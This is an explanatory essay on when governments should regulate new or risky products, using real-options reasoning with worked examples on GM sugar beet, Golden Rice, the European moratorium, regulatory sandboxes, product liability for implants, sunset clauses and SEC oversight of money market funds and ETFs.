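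Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, in *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, give the example of a farmer who could switch to a new kind of sugar beet by buying a planting machine, at a net cost of €1,600. Depending on next year's price, the new beet will bring an extra €300 or €100 a year from then on, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the average of €200 a year is worth €2,000, so buying now has an expected gain of €400. If the farmer waits a year and buys only if the price is high, the expected gain is

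0.5 × (3,000 − 1,600) ÷ 1.1 = €636.

The farmer who waits gives up a year's income but avoids spending €1,600 on a machine that may earn only €1,000. With the same proportional risk, the farmer should buy at once only if the average extra income is above about €274 a year, compared with €160 under the usual test. A lasting benefit, unlike a sunk cost, favours buying early. If the government offered a €500 grant for switching in either year, buying now would be worth €900 and waiting €864.

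### Two irreversibilities in one rule

When a government adopts a rule, it makes an investment that other people mostly pay for. Pindyck pointed out that environmental rules usually involve both sunk costs, which favour waiting, and lasting damage, which favours acting early. Power stations cannot recover the money they spend on scrubbers, which remove sulphur from their smoke, and some pollution stays in the air or water for decades. A conventional cost-benefit test ignores both irreversibilities, so it can favour regulating too early or too late.

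Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how close the balance can be. Factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and 2 per cent of the stock disappears each year. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the lifetime harm from one ton is 20 ÷ (0.04 + 0.02), or $333, and the harm from emitting 300,000 tons every year for ever is

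300,000 × 333 ÷ 0.04 = $2.5 billion.

A rule that ends the emissions costs $2 billion, all of it sunk, so it passes the conventional test by $0.5 billion.

The government could instead wait ten years, when it will know whether each ton does $30 or $10 of harm a year. The two are equally likely. The rule is worth its cost only if the harm is above $16, so the government would adopt it at $30 and not at $10. A dollar spent in ten years costs 67 cents today, so waiting saves 2 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.67 = $1.330 billion on average. It also adds $0.824 billion of harm from ten more years of emissions. If the government never adopts the rule, emissions continue after that, adding another $0.419 billion on average across the two cases. Waiting is therefore better by $0.087 billion.

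The table shows, in billions of dollars, how this result changes with the assumptions. The first four rows are Pindyck's, and the last applies the same method to a more severe bad case.

| Assumption | Cost saved by waiting | Harm added by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| The pollution disappears half as fast | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now, by 0.162 |
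| Future harm is either $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, by 0.506 |
| 90 per cent of the rule's cost is recoverable after ten years | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now, by 0.098 |
| Future harm is either $10 or $40 | 1.330 | 1.395 | Act now, by 0.065 |

In the third row, the average harm is still $20, but the two outcomes are further apart, and waiting becomes much more attractive. Pindyck calls the reason a "good news principle". A government that acted early regrets the rule only if the harm proves low, because if the harm proves high, the rule will be in force after ten years whether or not the government waited. If the harm proves low, the government will have paid $2 billion to prevent $1.25 billion of harm in the original example and none in the third row. Waiting is valuable only because it avoids this regret, so the better the good news might be, the stronger the case for waiting.

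The principle depends on keeping the average harm fixed. In the last row, the bad case is worse and the good case is unchanged, so the average harm rises and it becomes better to act now. Advocates of early action who point to a terrible possible outcome are usually arguing that the expected harm is larger than people think, which a conventional cost-benefit test can already take into account.

If a rule is partly reversible, the government can repeal it when the harm proves low. In the fourth row, repeal recovers $1.8 billion, which is more than the $1.25 billion of harm that would follow. Acting early becomes the better choice once the government can recover about 75 per cent of the cost. Below 62.5 per cent, it would keep the rule even if the harm proved low, so the power to repeal is worth nothing. Pindyck adds that firms expecting a repeal would delay some of their own spending, which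 makes more of the cost recoverable. But these firms may also keep polluting, which the example leaves out.

The strictness of a rule also affects when to adopt it. When Pindyck let the government choose how far to cut emissions, with each further ton costing more to eliminate, waiting was better by $0.068 billion if the first ton cost $4,000. If the first ton cost $1,000, acting now was better by $0.076 billion.

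These examples assume that the government will be as free to act in ten years as it is today, but by then the industry might be strong enough to block the rule. In the original example, losing the chance to act on bad news would cost $0.59 billion on average, so a 15 per cent chance that the industry could block the rule is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting.

### Thresholds that move with uncertainty

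A government can adopt a rule in any year, not just at two fixed dates. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, assumes that the harm from pollution drifts up and down at random, so that officials always know its present size but never its future. They should adopt the rule when its expected benefits reach the cost multiplied by

γ ÷ (γ − 1), where γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

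Here r is the discount rate, σ is the size of the yearly fluctuations, and the harm neither grows nor shrinks on average. If r is 4 per cent and σ is 20 per cent, γ is 2, so the benefits must be twice the cost. If σ is 10 per cent instead, they need to be only 1.4 times the cost.

The hurdle is high because adopting the rule commits society to its whole cost at once, while deferring it for a month adds only a month's pollution. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) reviewed studies of climate change that made similar assumptions. Most found that the sunk cost of cutting emissions outweighed the persistence of greenhouse gases, which favoured going slowly.

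Studies that allowed for a catastrophe could instead favour cutting emissions early, but only if the danger rose steeply with the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. If a catastrophe is equally likely whatever people emit, it is a reason to emit more now, since fewer people may be around to suffer the effects later. Pindyck concluded that researchers had not settled whether to cut emissions quickly, because these studies relied on assumed catastrophes and nobody had good evidence of how likely they were.

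### The precautionary principle

While economists were working out reasons to defer rules, governments were signing agreements against doing so. The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective measures. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, distinguishes prevention, which deals with a risk whose probability is known and stable, from precaution, a temporary response to missing knowledge that officials should revise as the science improves.

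Treich's example of excessive waiting is the ozone layer. Scientists had warned by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, until 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Controls would probably have failed a conventional test in 1974, because a catastrophe seemed unlikely and the controls were expensive, but that test would not have accounted for how long the damage would last.

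Gollier and colleagues gave the precautionary principle a precise economic meaning. They compared two societies that face the same risk from a substance and differ only in how much scientific progress they expect. In their sense, the principle holds if the society that expects more progress should use less of the substance today. The principle can fail even when the harm is real, because it concerns only whether the prospect of better science is a reason to cut back further than the expected harm already justifies.

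The prospect of better science later affects how much a society uses now in two ways. People will be able to adjust their later use to the facts, which makes them better off on average and so less worried about using more today. But their later choices will also vary more with the news, and prudent people prepare for a more variable future by using less now. The second effect is stronger only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion, the condition described earlier. With constant relative risk aversion γ, this means γ is below 1.

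They also simulated a substance of which 90 per cent stays toxic from one period to the next. With γ at 0.5, people who expected no new evidence used 10 units at first. Those who expected evidence strong enough to move their belief from 50 per cent to 70 or 30 per cent used 4 units, and fewer than 2 if nobody could remove the substance faster than it decayed. With γ at 1, expecting evidence made no difference unless the evidence was strong enough that people might wish to undo their past use. With γ at 2, when people could remove the substance faster than it decayed, the prospect of better evidence led them to use more.

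The economic case for the principle therefore depends partly on the value of γ, about which economists disagree. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates range from 0.1 to 100, and that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have returned so much more than bonds. Many climate models set γ at 1, which may be why learning hardly affected the best policy in those models. When γ is above 1, the irreversibility of the damage still favours caution, but the effect of learning favours more use, and either can be stronger.

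The principle can also serve people who have other reasons to oppose a product. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that groups may exploit a lack of evidence to promote their own interests, for example by keeping out foreign competitors.

### The European moratorium on genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops became the main test of precaution in Europe. The European Union stopped approving new ones in 1998, although no law banned them. Several governments said they would block approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place, and this de facto moratorium lasted until 2004. Pindyck had reasoned that a rule should meet a higher standard if it is hard to undo. Economists applied the same reasoning to GM crops, because releasing them might be impossible to undo.

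Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, applied this to sugar beet that tolerates a broad weedkiller. Farmers could spray less often and with less toxic chemicals, but the new genes might spread to wild beets and produce weeds that the chemical no longer killed. Nobody could put a value on that harm. The study therefore calculated how large it would have to be to justify the moratorium:

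largest tolerable lasting harm = lasting benefit + yearly gain ÷ hurdle.

The yearly gain to farmers averaged €199 per hectare, and the lasting benefit from using less pesticide was €1.59 per hectare. Dividing the farmers' gain by the average hurdle of 1.67 and adding the pesticide benefit gives €121 per hectare. Across all of Europe's beet fields, that is €103 million a year, or about €1 per household. The moratorium cost farmers about €169 million a year in lost gains.

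Demont and colleagues drew different conclusions from these figures in two publications. In the 2003 paper they leaned towards the moratorium. They reasoned that European shoppers would pay a good deal to avoid GM food, so an average household probably valued the possible harm at more than €1 a year. In the chapter with the farmer's example, they doubted that the real harm could be as large as the tolerable harm, which was 76 times the lasting benefit from using less pesticide. Neither comparison is convincing. Shoppers may avoid GM food for reasons unrelated to wild beets, and the benefit of less spraying is a poor guide to the cost of a weed that spreads.

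The hurdle is also open to question. Without it, the tolerable harm would be about €200 per hectare, so the option value of waiting lowers the limit by about 40 per cent. But the hurdle is based on swings in farmers' earnings from sugar beet between 1973 and 1995, and it ranges from 1.25 in France to 3.69 in Finland. The calculation treats the ecological harm as known and fixed, so a government that waited on this basis would learn whether the crop was profitable, but not whether its genes would spread.

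Demont and colleagues report that most ecological studies doubted whether field trials could predict what would happen on ordinary farms. If those doubts were right, learning about the ecological harm meant learning by doing, and keeping the crop off European farms also delayed the evidence. Farmers in the United States, Canada and Argentina were planting other GM crops on a large scale, and Europe could learn from their experience about matters such as food safety, but much less about wild beets on European coasts.

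The word "irreversible" also covers costs that remain after damage to nature has been undone. Some maize contains a gene that kills an insect pest, the corn borer, but the insects may become resistant. They can lose their resistance once farmers stop planting the maize, so biologists may call the change reversible. Farmers would still not recover the money they lost in the years when the crop failed. In one illustration by Demont and colleagues, adopting the maize at once is worth 60 and waiting a year is worth 171, even though the insects lose their resistance completely.

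Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont (2006) applied the same method to more crops and estimated that the moratorium cost the European Union more, about €309 million a year for sugar beet and two kinds of GM maize together. This is still small for an economy of that size. The loss from holding back a crop can be much greater where the crop would have prevented disease.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is rice with added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year. Researchers made a prototype in 1999, and the developers planned to give the seed free to poor farmers. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that India lost 1.4 million healthy years of life, with later years discounted, by not introducing the rice between 2002 and 2012. They used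 the pessimistic scenario from an earlier health study, in which the rice would save about 204,000 healthy years of life annually, roughly 9 per cent of those India lost to the deficiency.

They valued each of these years at a low figure of $500. At that value, introducing the rice in 2002 would have been worth $2.76 billion after costs, and a ten-year delay lost about $0.71 billion of that. They also asked what could make such a delay rational. Suppose the government feared some lasting cost, G, saw an even chance that the fear was unfounded, and expected to find out after ten years on average. Waiting was worth 0.5 × 2.76 × 0.77, or $1.07 billion, where 0.77 is the discount for the uncertain delay. Introducing the rice at once was worth 2.76 − G. Delay made sense only if G was at least $1.70 billion, or $199 million a year over the decade.

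Wesseler and Zilberman interpret this figure as the economic power of the rice's opponents, which they infer from the delay. They assume that India could have had the rice in 2002 and chose to wait, so any delay from other causes also counts as the opponents' power.

The model explains why opponents have reason to raise new concerns just before a decision. Waiting costs little if an answer seems near. If the government expected to learn the truth in two years instead of ten, a feared cost of $1.46 billion would be enough to justify waiting. Opponents who keep raising questions that seem answerable within a year or two can therefore make the delay longer than the government would have accepted at the start.

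Critics disputed the starting date. WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020) reports that Glenn Stone, an anthropologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher at the University of Sussex, called the claim that the rice was nearly ready in 2002 "silly". Breeders still had to cross the new genes into varieties that grew well in Asia. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines received the first seeds in 2001 and was running confined field trials by 2008, according to WashU's *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth*. In 2017 the institute said the rice still needed suitable varieties, government approval and proof that it improved people's vitamin A levels. The new strains also yielded less than the rice farmers already grew, according to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*,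 so farmers might not have planted them even with approval.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. If the rice could have been ready in 2007, the loss up to 2012 falls from $0.71 billion to about $0.33 billion, and from 1.4 million healthy life years to about 660,000. If it could not have been ready before 2012, regulation caused no loss in that decade.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Regulators approve each insertion of new genes separately, and testing many at once would have been too expensive, so developers had to choose one and cross it into each local variety over several generations. Critics said that other remedies for vitamin A deficiency existed, and Wesseler and Zilberman answered that the deficiency was still common in South Asia and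 sub-Saharan Africa.

The reply makes it harder to separate technical delay from regulatory delay, but does not show how much earlier the rice would have been ready under lighter rules. Lower yields would have been a problem under any rules. The claim that regulation caused some deaths is therefore much better supported than any particular estimate of how many. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for planting, but a court there revoked the approval in 2024.

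## Provisional approval, flexible laws and supervised trials (2004–2024)

Pindyck had compared an environmental rule to an investment with a sunk cost. In 2004 the law-and-economics scholars Parisi, Fon and Ghei extended the comparison to lawmaking in general, since a legislature cannot recover the time and effort it spends on a law that proves ineffective. Fagan and Khan's model in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* favours delay when lawmaking costs are sunk, uncertainty is falling, the law's value will grow, and the law would do little good in the short term.

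A rule for a new product with few users often meets all of these conditions. But the model covers only the timing of a law and treats its content as fixed. Other economists and lawyers looked for ways to act early and correct mistakes cheaply afterwards.

### Vague laws and precise ones

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a precise law, and a ban on "excessive speed" is a vague one that leaves courts to decide each case. Precise laws give clearer guidance but go out of date sooner. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) treats vagueness as a kind of flexibility and finds that precision makes waiting more valuable. Its final version concludes that the less precise a law is, the less lawmakers should delay it.

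Suppose a product will do harm of 20 this year and 80 next year, and its design has an even chance of changing after this year. Any law costs 60. A precise law prevents all the harm, but it becomes useless if the design changes, and the legislature must then spend another 60 to replace it. A vague law prevents nine-tenths of the harm whatever the design.

| Type of law | Enact now | Wait a year |
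|---|---|---|
| Precise | 10 | 20 |
| Vague | 30 | 12 |

A legislature that will only enact a precise law should wait, but it would do better to enact a vague law now, as long as that law prevents more than 80 per cent of the harm. The example favours vague laws by assuming that both kinds cost the same. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise laws cost more to write, while vague ones cost more to interpret and enforce.

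Flexible laws can also discourage inventors. Anderlini, Immordino and colleagues (2012), in *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth*, compared a law fixed before an invention with one that legislators choose after seeing it. Suppose an invention costs 60 to develop and would bring buyers a gain of 50. Under a lenient law the inventor would earn 100 and the public would suffer harm of 80. Under a strict law the inventor would earn 40 and the harm would be 10. Once the invention exists, legislators will choose the strict law, because its net benefit is 50 + 40 − 10 = 80, compared with 50 + 100 − 80 = 70 under the lenient law. The inventor foresees that earning 40 would not cover the cost of 60, and never starts. A lenient law fixed in advance would have left society better off by 70 − 60 = 10.

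Anderlini and colleagues concluded that fixed laws are better when a technology is new, because new harms then tend to be large compared with the gains in productivity. They found flexible laws better at the intermediate stage and the two kinds equally good once the technology is mature. Their early-stage recommendation conflicts with that of Obidzinski and Deffains because the two models address different dangers. A vague law protects against obsolescence, whereas a fixed one reassures investors who fear stricter treatment later. But a fixed law reassures investors only if legislators cannot change it, and few legislatures can bind their successors that firmly.

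### Approving a product and watching it

A regulator can also approve a product provisionally. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model a product that is either good or bad for society. Before sale, a firm pays for experiments with public results. After sale, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. Unlike Carpenter's drug agency, which could not undo the damage of a mistaken approval, this regulator can withdraw the product and stop the harm.

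The best policy has three thresholds for q, the probability that the product is good. During the experiments, the regulator abandons the product if q falls to the lowest threshold and approves it if q reaches the highest. After approval, it withdraws the product if q falls to the middle threshold. The regulator may therefore keep a product on sale on evidence too weak to justify approving it. Before approval, it can reduce the uncertainty with more experiments, without exposing the public. After approval, the evidence comes from people using the product, and withdrawal, which is final in the model, would stop that evidence from accumulating.

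The model's formulas imply that the regulator should withdraw the product when

q ÷ (1 − q) = (yearly loss if bad ÷ yearly gain if good) × (R − 1) ÷ R,

where R = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

R has the same form as the γ in Pindyck's hurdle, but σ here measures how much the odds that the product is good fluctuate in a year. Suppose the product brings a gain of 10 a year if good and a loss of 10 a year if bad. A regulator who ignored later evidence would withdraw it as soon as q fell below one half. With r at 4 per cent and σ at 20 per cent, R is 2, and the regulator should wait until q falls to one third before withdrawing it. If evidence arrives faster, so that σ is 50 per cent, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

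This patience is justified only if the harm stops when the product is withdrawn. If each year on the market also causes lasting damage, the yearly loss should include it. If that raises the loss from 10 to 30, the threshold rises from one third to 60 per cent.

Suppose a firm earns 4 a year whether its product is good or bad. Without regulation, it would skip the experiments, start selling at once and never stop. Henry and colleagues compare three ways of changing this behaviour.

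**Liability** makes the firm pay damages each year if the product is bad. Paying for all the harm would give the firm the right incentives if it kept the whole benefit of a good product, but here it keeps only 4 of the 10. The victims of a bad product lose 14 a year, because society's loss of 10 is net of the firm's profit of 4. Full damages would leave the firm with 4 a year from a good product and −10 from a bad one, and it would withdraw the product when q fell to 56 per cent, much too early. Damages of 8 would lead it to withdraw at the right point, one third. But the firm would then have only two-fifths of society's stake in the outcome, so it would give up on promising products too soon and launch others after too little testing.

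Under withdrawal orders, a firm keeps its profit until the regulator acts. It therefore has more to gain from a successful product and continues experimenting for longer than it would if liability for damages led it to withdraw at the same point. If experiments are cheap, it also starts selling earlier.

Approval lets the regulator set the standards for both entering and leaving the market, but the regulator still cannot make a firm continue experiments. A firm that keeps most of the benefit but bears none of the harm will test a poor product for too long, hoping that the results will eventually reach the standard, while a firm that keeps little of the benefit will give up too early.

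The best combination of liability, approval standards and withdrawal standards depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If that share is large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, the regulator should remove liability and set lenient standards for approval and withdrawal, so that testing is worth the firm's money. If the share is small, the regulator can set both standards at the best level for society and use liability to discourage excessive testing.

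Henry and colleagues find this pattern in practice. Most consumer products face little besides liability, aircraft face quick certification and heavy liability, and drugs face long trials and few lawsuits. The fit is loose, however. Drugs took an average of twelve years to go from pre-clinical testing to approval, which is hardly lenient, though they suggest that research subsidies reduce the need for leniency. In 2008 the US Supreme Court shielded makers of approved medical devices from state lawsuits, but a year later it refused to do the same for drug companies, whose products often benefit many people besides their makers.

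The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about relying on liability. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the plane 394 days after its first flight. After two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, the US government grounded it. Neither Boeing nor the airlines had withdrawn it voluntarily, although the model predicts that the prospect of paying damages would lead to early withdrawal.

### What lawsuits did to medical implants

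Liability seems to hinder innovation less than approval does, because a firm can start selling without permission. Early evidence even suggested that liability encouraged research. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, perhaps because they were looking for safer designs. A 2017 study found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice.

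Galasso and Luo (2019) describe a case with the opposite result in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, each containing about five cents' worth of polymer from DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had the money to pay. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the material. It won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

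Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Many suppliers then stopped selling to makers of any permanent implant, including pacemakers and heart valves. In one industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as the main reason. A supplier can cover a small extra risk by charging more, but no implant maker would have paid enough to cover the cost of defending hundreds of cases.

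Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but implant patents then fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. Patients' fear of implants could have caused some of the overall fall, but it should have affected foreign firms too. Applications for polymer patents did not fall, even at DuPont, because medical customers were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

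In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. It never rose above its usual level to make up for the lost years, which suggests that the earlier fall did more than delay new devices. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the harm that some of them might have done.

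The courts ended up siding with DuPont, so the damage came from uncertainty about liability. In the model of Henry and colleagues, a firm knows in advance what it will pay if its product is bad, but DuPont and the suppliers who watched its legal bills grow did not. A legislature that wants to rely on liability can therefore do some good by settling early who is liable, as Congress eventually did for implants.

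Later evidence suggests that lawsuits against device makers themselves do less lasting damage. The Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* summarises a study of 37 large groups of lawsuits against 16 firms. The firms introduced about 40 per cent fewer new products in the affected categories while the litigation lasted, typically about seven years. Product introductions recovered soon afterwards, and patenting did not slow.

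Control after sale can also discourage firms from looking for harm. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus study a firm that must divide its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers, and a regulator that can act only once the product is on sale. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator will allow a product whose dangers are unknown, so a firm that discovers a danger gains nothing and faces a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator will ban the product unless the firm reveals its dangers, but a firm that reveals them loses all its profit to the fine. The firm has no reason to investigate in either case.

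The regulator has to depart from the policy that would otherwise be best to make firms investigate, for instance by limiting fines on firms that disclose a serious danger. Each firm investigates less when it has competitors, but several firms together may still discover more than a monopolist would.

### The British sandbox

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known regulatory sandbox in June 2016. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, a firm must have a genuinely innovative product that would benefit consumers, need the sandbox to test it, and be ready to start testing. The FCA may then give the firm a restricted licence, waive certain rules or promise not to take enforcement action. In return, the firm accepts safeguards, such as holding extra capital or having a qualified adviser check an automated adviser's recommendations.

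The FCA reported that at least 40 per cent of the firms that finished the first round of tests received investment during or after them. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have received investment anyway. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) used the fact that firms entered in successive groups to compare the capital raised by British financial technology firms that had entered with that raised by similar firms that had not, from 2014 to 2019. Firms raised 15 per cent more capital as a result of entering. According to VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, entry also increased the probability of raising any capital by about 50 per cent. Cornelli and colleagues attribute these effects to lower regulatory costs and to investors knowing more about the firms.

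Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion about the firms themselves, finding some evidence that the FCA chose better companies but no significant increase in those companies' momentum after they took part.

A regulatory sandbox that does nothing for firms can look effective if it admits the stronger applicants. According to the ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* (2022), the FCA chose 13 of the 48 firms that had applied since August 2021. Suppose the sandbox had no effect, and half the applicants were strong firms with a 60 per cent chance of raising money, while the rest were weak firms with a 20 per cent chance. If the FCA picked 11 strong firms and two weak ones, about 54 per cent of the chosen firms would raise money, compared with 35 per cent of the rejected ones.

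Cornelli and colleagues' method removes much of this problem, because a firm that was always stronger would also have raised more money before it entered. The method cannot fully remove a difference in timing, because the FCA admits firms that are ready to test, and these firms are often about to attract investors. Comparing early entrants with later ones helps only partly, since the later ones may not have been ready when the early ones entered.

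If firms outside the sandbox also benefited from it, comparing them with firms inside it creates a bias in the opposite direction, understating the scheme's total effect. Hellmann and colleagues found that after one firm joined, more start-ups entered the same industry and other start-ups in it raised more money.

Funding is also an incomplete measure of success. A sandbox is supposed to show the regulator whether a product is safe and which rules it needs, but neither study measures how much the FCA learned or how many customers avoided a loss. A test on a limited number of customers can reveal that a payment app fails or an automated adviser gives bad advice, but not a danger that appears only when many people use a product.

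### Laws that expire

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The earlier example of a rule that costs 40 shows why this can help. Suppose the cost is split into two yearly payments of 20. The product has a one-half probability of being harmful, and if it is, the rule prevents harm of 20 in the first year and 80 in the second. If the rule lapses after the first year when the product proves harmless, it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. Deferring the rule is worth the same but leaves people unprotected in the first year. If legislators renew the rule regardless of what they have learned, it is worth only 10.

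Legislators must therefore be willing to let a temporary law lapse, and while it is in force somebody must find out whether the product is harmful. If the law prevents the harm, people may not be able to see that the product would have caused any, so finding out requires research or a comparison with places that have no such law.

There is little evidence on how sunset clauses work in practice. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* gives the example of the USA Patriot Act, a 2001 surveillance law that was due to expire in 2005 but that Congress extended several times. Ordinary regulations seldom change either, as the Deloitte study of US codes found, so governments should treat most of the costs of regulation as sunk.

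Temporary laws can also discourage the private investment that helps a law work. In Fagan and Khan's model, people invest in precautions that complement a coming law, for example by moving to land behind a planned sea wall, and they invest less the longer the government delays. They would have a similar reason to invest less if they expected the law to lapse. Pindyck had noticed the same effect in firms that expect a law to be repealed.

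The main official guidance for US federal agencies on such choices is Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to cost-benefit analysis. A draft revision in April 2023 suggested using real-options analysis in "some situations", such as rules on exhaustible resources or endangered species. The Center for Growth and Opportunity wanted agencies to use it much more widely, because regulations themselves are hard to reverse.

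The government adopted a revised circular in November 2023, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Under that version, for any rule with partly irreversible costs, agencies can put a value on the option to delay if waiting would reduce uncertainty, and count that value as a cost of acting immediately. They must also weigh the harm that delay would do to health, safety and the environment. The circular does not bind Congress, which can pass laws without these calculations.

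## What regulators can still do once an industry has grown (2008–2025)

Delaying regulation has value only if the government can still act later, and an entrenched industry may prevent that. *For Regulators, It's All About Timing* (Robertson, 2023) follows this problem through money market funds, exchange-traded funds and crypto-assets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, dealt with all three.

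### Money market funds

A money market fund invests savers' money in short-term debt, such as Treasury bills and loans to large companies, and lets them withdraw it at any time. The first opened in 1972, when market interest rates were higher than the rates regulators let banks pay. These funds try to keep each share worth $1, so they feel like bank accounts, but they have no deposit insurance.

The fixed price gives investors a reason to run. Suppose a fund has sold 1,000 shares and its assets have fallen to $997. Each share is worth 99.7 cents, which the fund rounds up to $1. If investors redeem 400 shares at $1 each, $597 is left to back the other 600, or 99.5 cents a share. One more redemption at $1 pushes the value below 99.5 cents, so the fund can no longer round up to $1, and the investors who stayed bear the whole loss.

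People in the market understood this early. Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) quotes a 1978 handbook that described such a run. In 1977, when there were fewer than a hundred funds, the SEC tried to restrict the accounting that kept their share price at $1. The industry resisted, and the SEC granted exemptions. In 1983 it adopted a rule that allowed the fixed price if funds limited what they bought.

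Congress also had a chance to act when Volcker (1981), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked it for power to make money market funds hold reserves, as banks did, against shares that customers used for payments. He mainly wanted to control the money supply and make competition with banks fairer. The funds had grown from $60 billion to $120 billion since Congress left them out of a banking law the year before.

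By then money-market funds had loyal customers. In May 1981 the Rhode Island legislature passed a bill restricting the funds. Shareholders made more than 900 calls to the capitol in a day, and the governor vetoed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money-fund investors show plenty of clout on state and US legislation*. In Utah, 7,000 of the 20,000 shareholders contacted their legislators, according to Reason's *The New Money Market*. The industry organised much of this protest. Funds put flyers in their quarterly statements, and Financial History (2011) credits their trade association with a newspaper and radio advertising campaign that helped defeat the bills in every state. Congress did not give Volcker the power either.

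Banks lost these fights despite having offices and lobbyists throughout the country. The funds were a smaller industry, based in a few states, but their customers were savers who would lose interest income if the bills passed. The number of people who will write to a legislator may therefore matter more than an industry's size.

For the next 25 years the funds looked safe. Only one, a small fund, broke the buck, meaning its shares fell too far below $1 to round up. But Schapiro (2012), then the SEC's chair, reported in *Statement of SEC Chairman Mary L. Schapiro on Money Market Fund Reform* that sponsors had supported their funds or asked for relief more than 300 times since the 1980s. Waiting to regulate provides evidence only if the harm is visible, and here sponsors had covered most of the losses before investors noticed them.

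In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund lost money on debt issued by the bank Lehman Brothers, and the value of its shares fell below $1. Within days investors withdrew more than $300 billion from funds that held private debt. Companies that borrowed from these funds to pay their bills could not easily replace the money, so the Treasury temporarily guaranteed the funds and the Federal Reserve lent to support them.

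In 2010 the SEC tightened the limits on what money market funds could hold, largely following recommendations from an industry working group. Its chair, Mary Schapiro, then wanted to change the structure that made runs possible, but in August 2012 three of the SEC's five commissioners refused even to publish a proposal for public comment. Two years later the SEC required institutional funds that held private debt to let their share price float. It also allowed funds to charge for withdrawals or suspend them in a crisis. According to Federal Reserve History, the possibility of these fees and suspensions worsened the run of March 2020 by giving investors a new reason to leave early.

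Macartney, McCracken and Watson (2026) studied the next attempt in *If it looks like a duck, and quacks like a duck…*, using official papers, more than 150 consultation responses and 12 interviews. In December 2021 the SEC proposed swing pricing, which lowers the price paid to departing investors when withdrawals are heavy. Fund companies had long told bank regulators that their funds were investments, not deposits. Now they told the SEC that the funds met withdrawals from cash, so a tool designed for other investment funds did not suit them. In July 2023 the SEC dropped swing pricing, introduced a fee on withdrawals instead, and required funds to hold more cash-like assets.

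The SEC may have given way to pressure, or it may have been persuaded by a good argument, since it said that a fee would achieve the same goal better. In either case, by 2023 regulators could change what money market funds held and some of the terms of withdrawal, but most funds still had a fixed price and none had to hold capital as a bank does. The industry was worth $7.89 trillion in 2026.

### Exchange-traded funds

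An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a collection of investments, often all the shares in an index, and investors buy and sell the fund's shares on a stock exchange. American law did not provide for ETFs, so from 1992 the SEC approved them case by case by granting exemptions. By 2019 it had issued more than 300 exemptions, and there were about 2,000 ETFs with $3.3 trillion in assets. That year it replaced most of the exemptions with a general rule. By September 2025 ETFs held about $12.5 trillion.

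This looks like the provisional approval that economists recommend. The SEC could set conditions in each exemption and watch the results before writing a general rule. However, Robertson sees little social harm in ordinary ETFs, so the SEC never had to test whether it could still restrict them.

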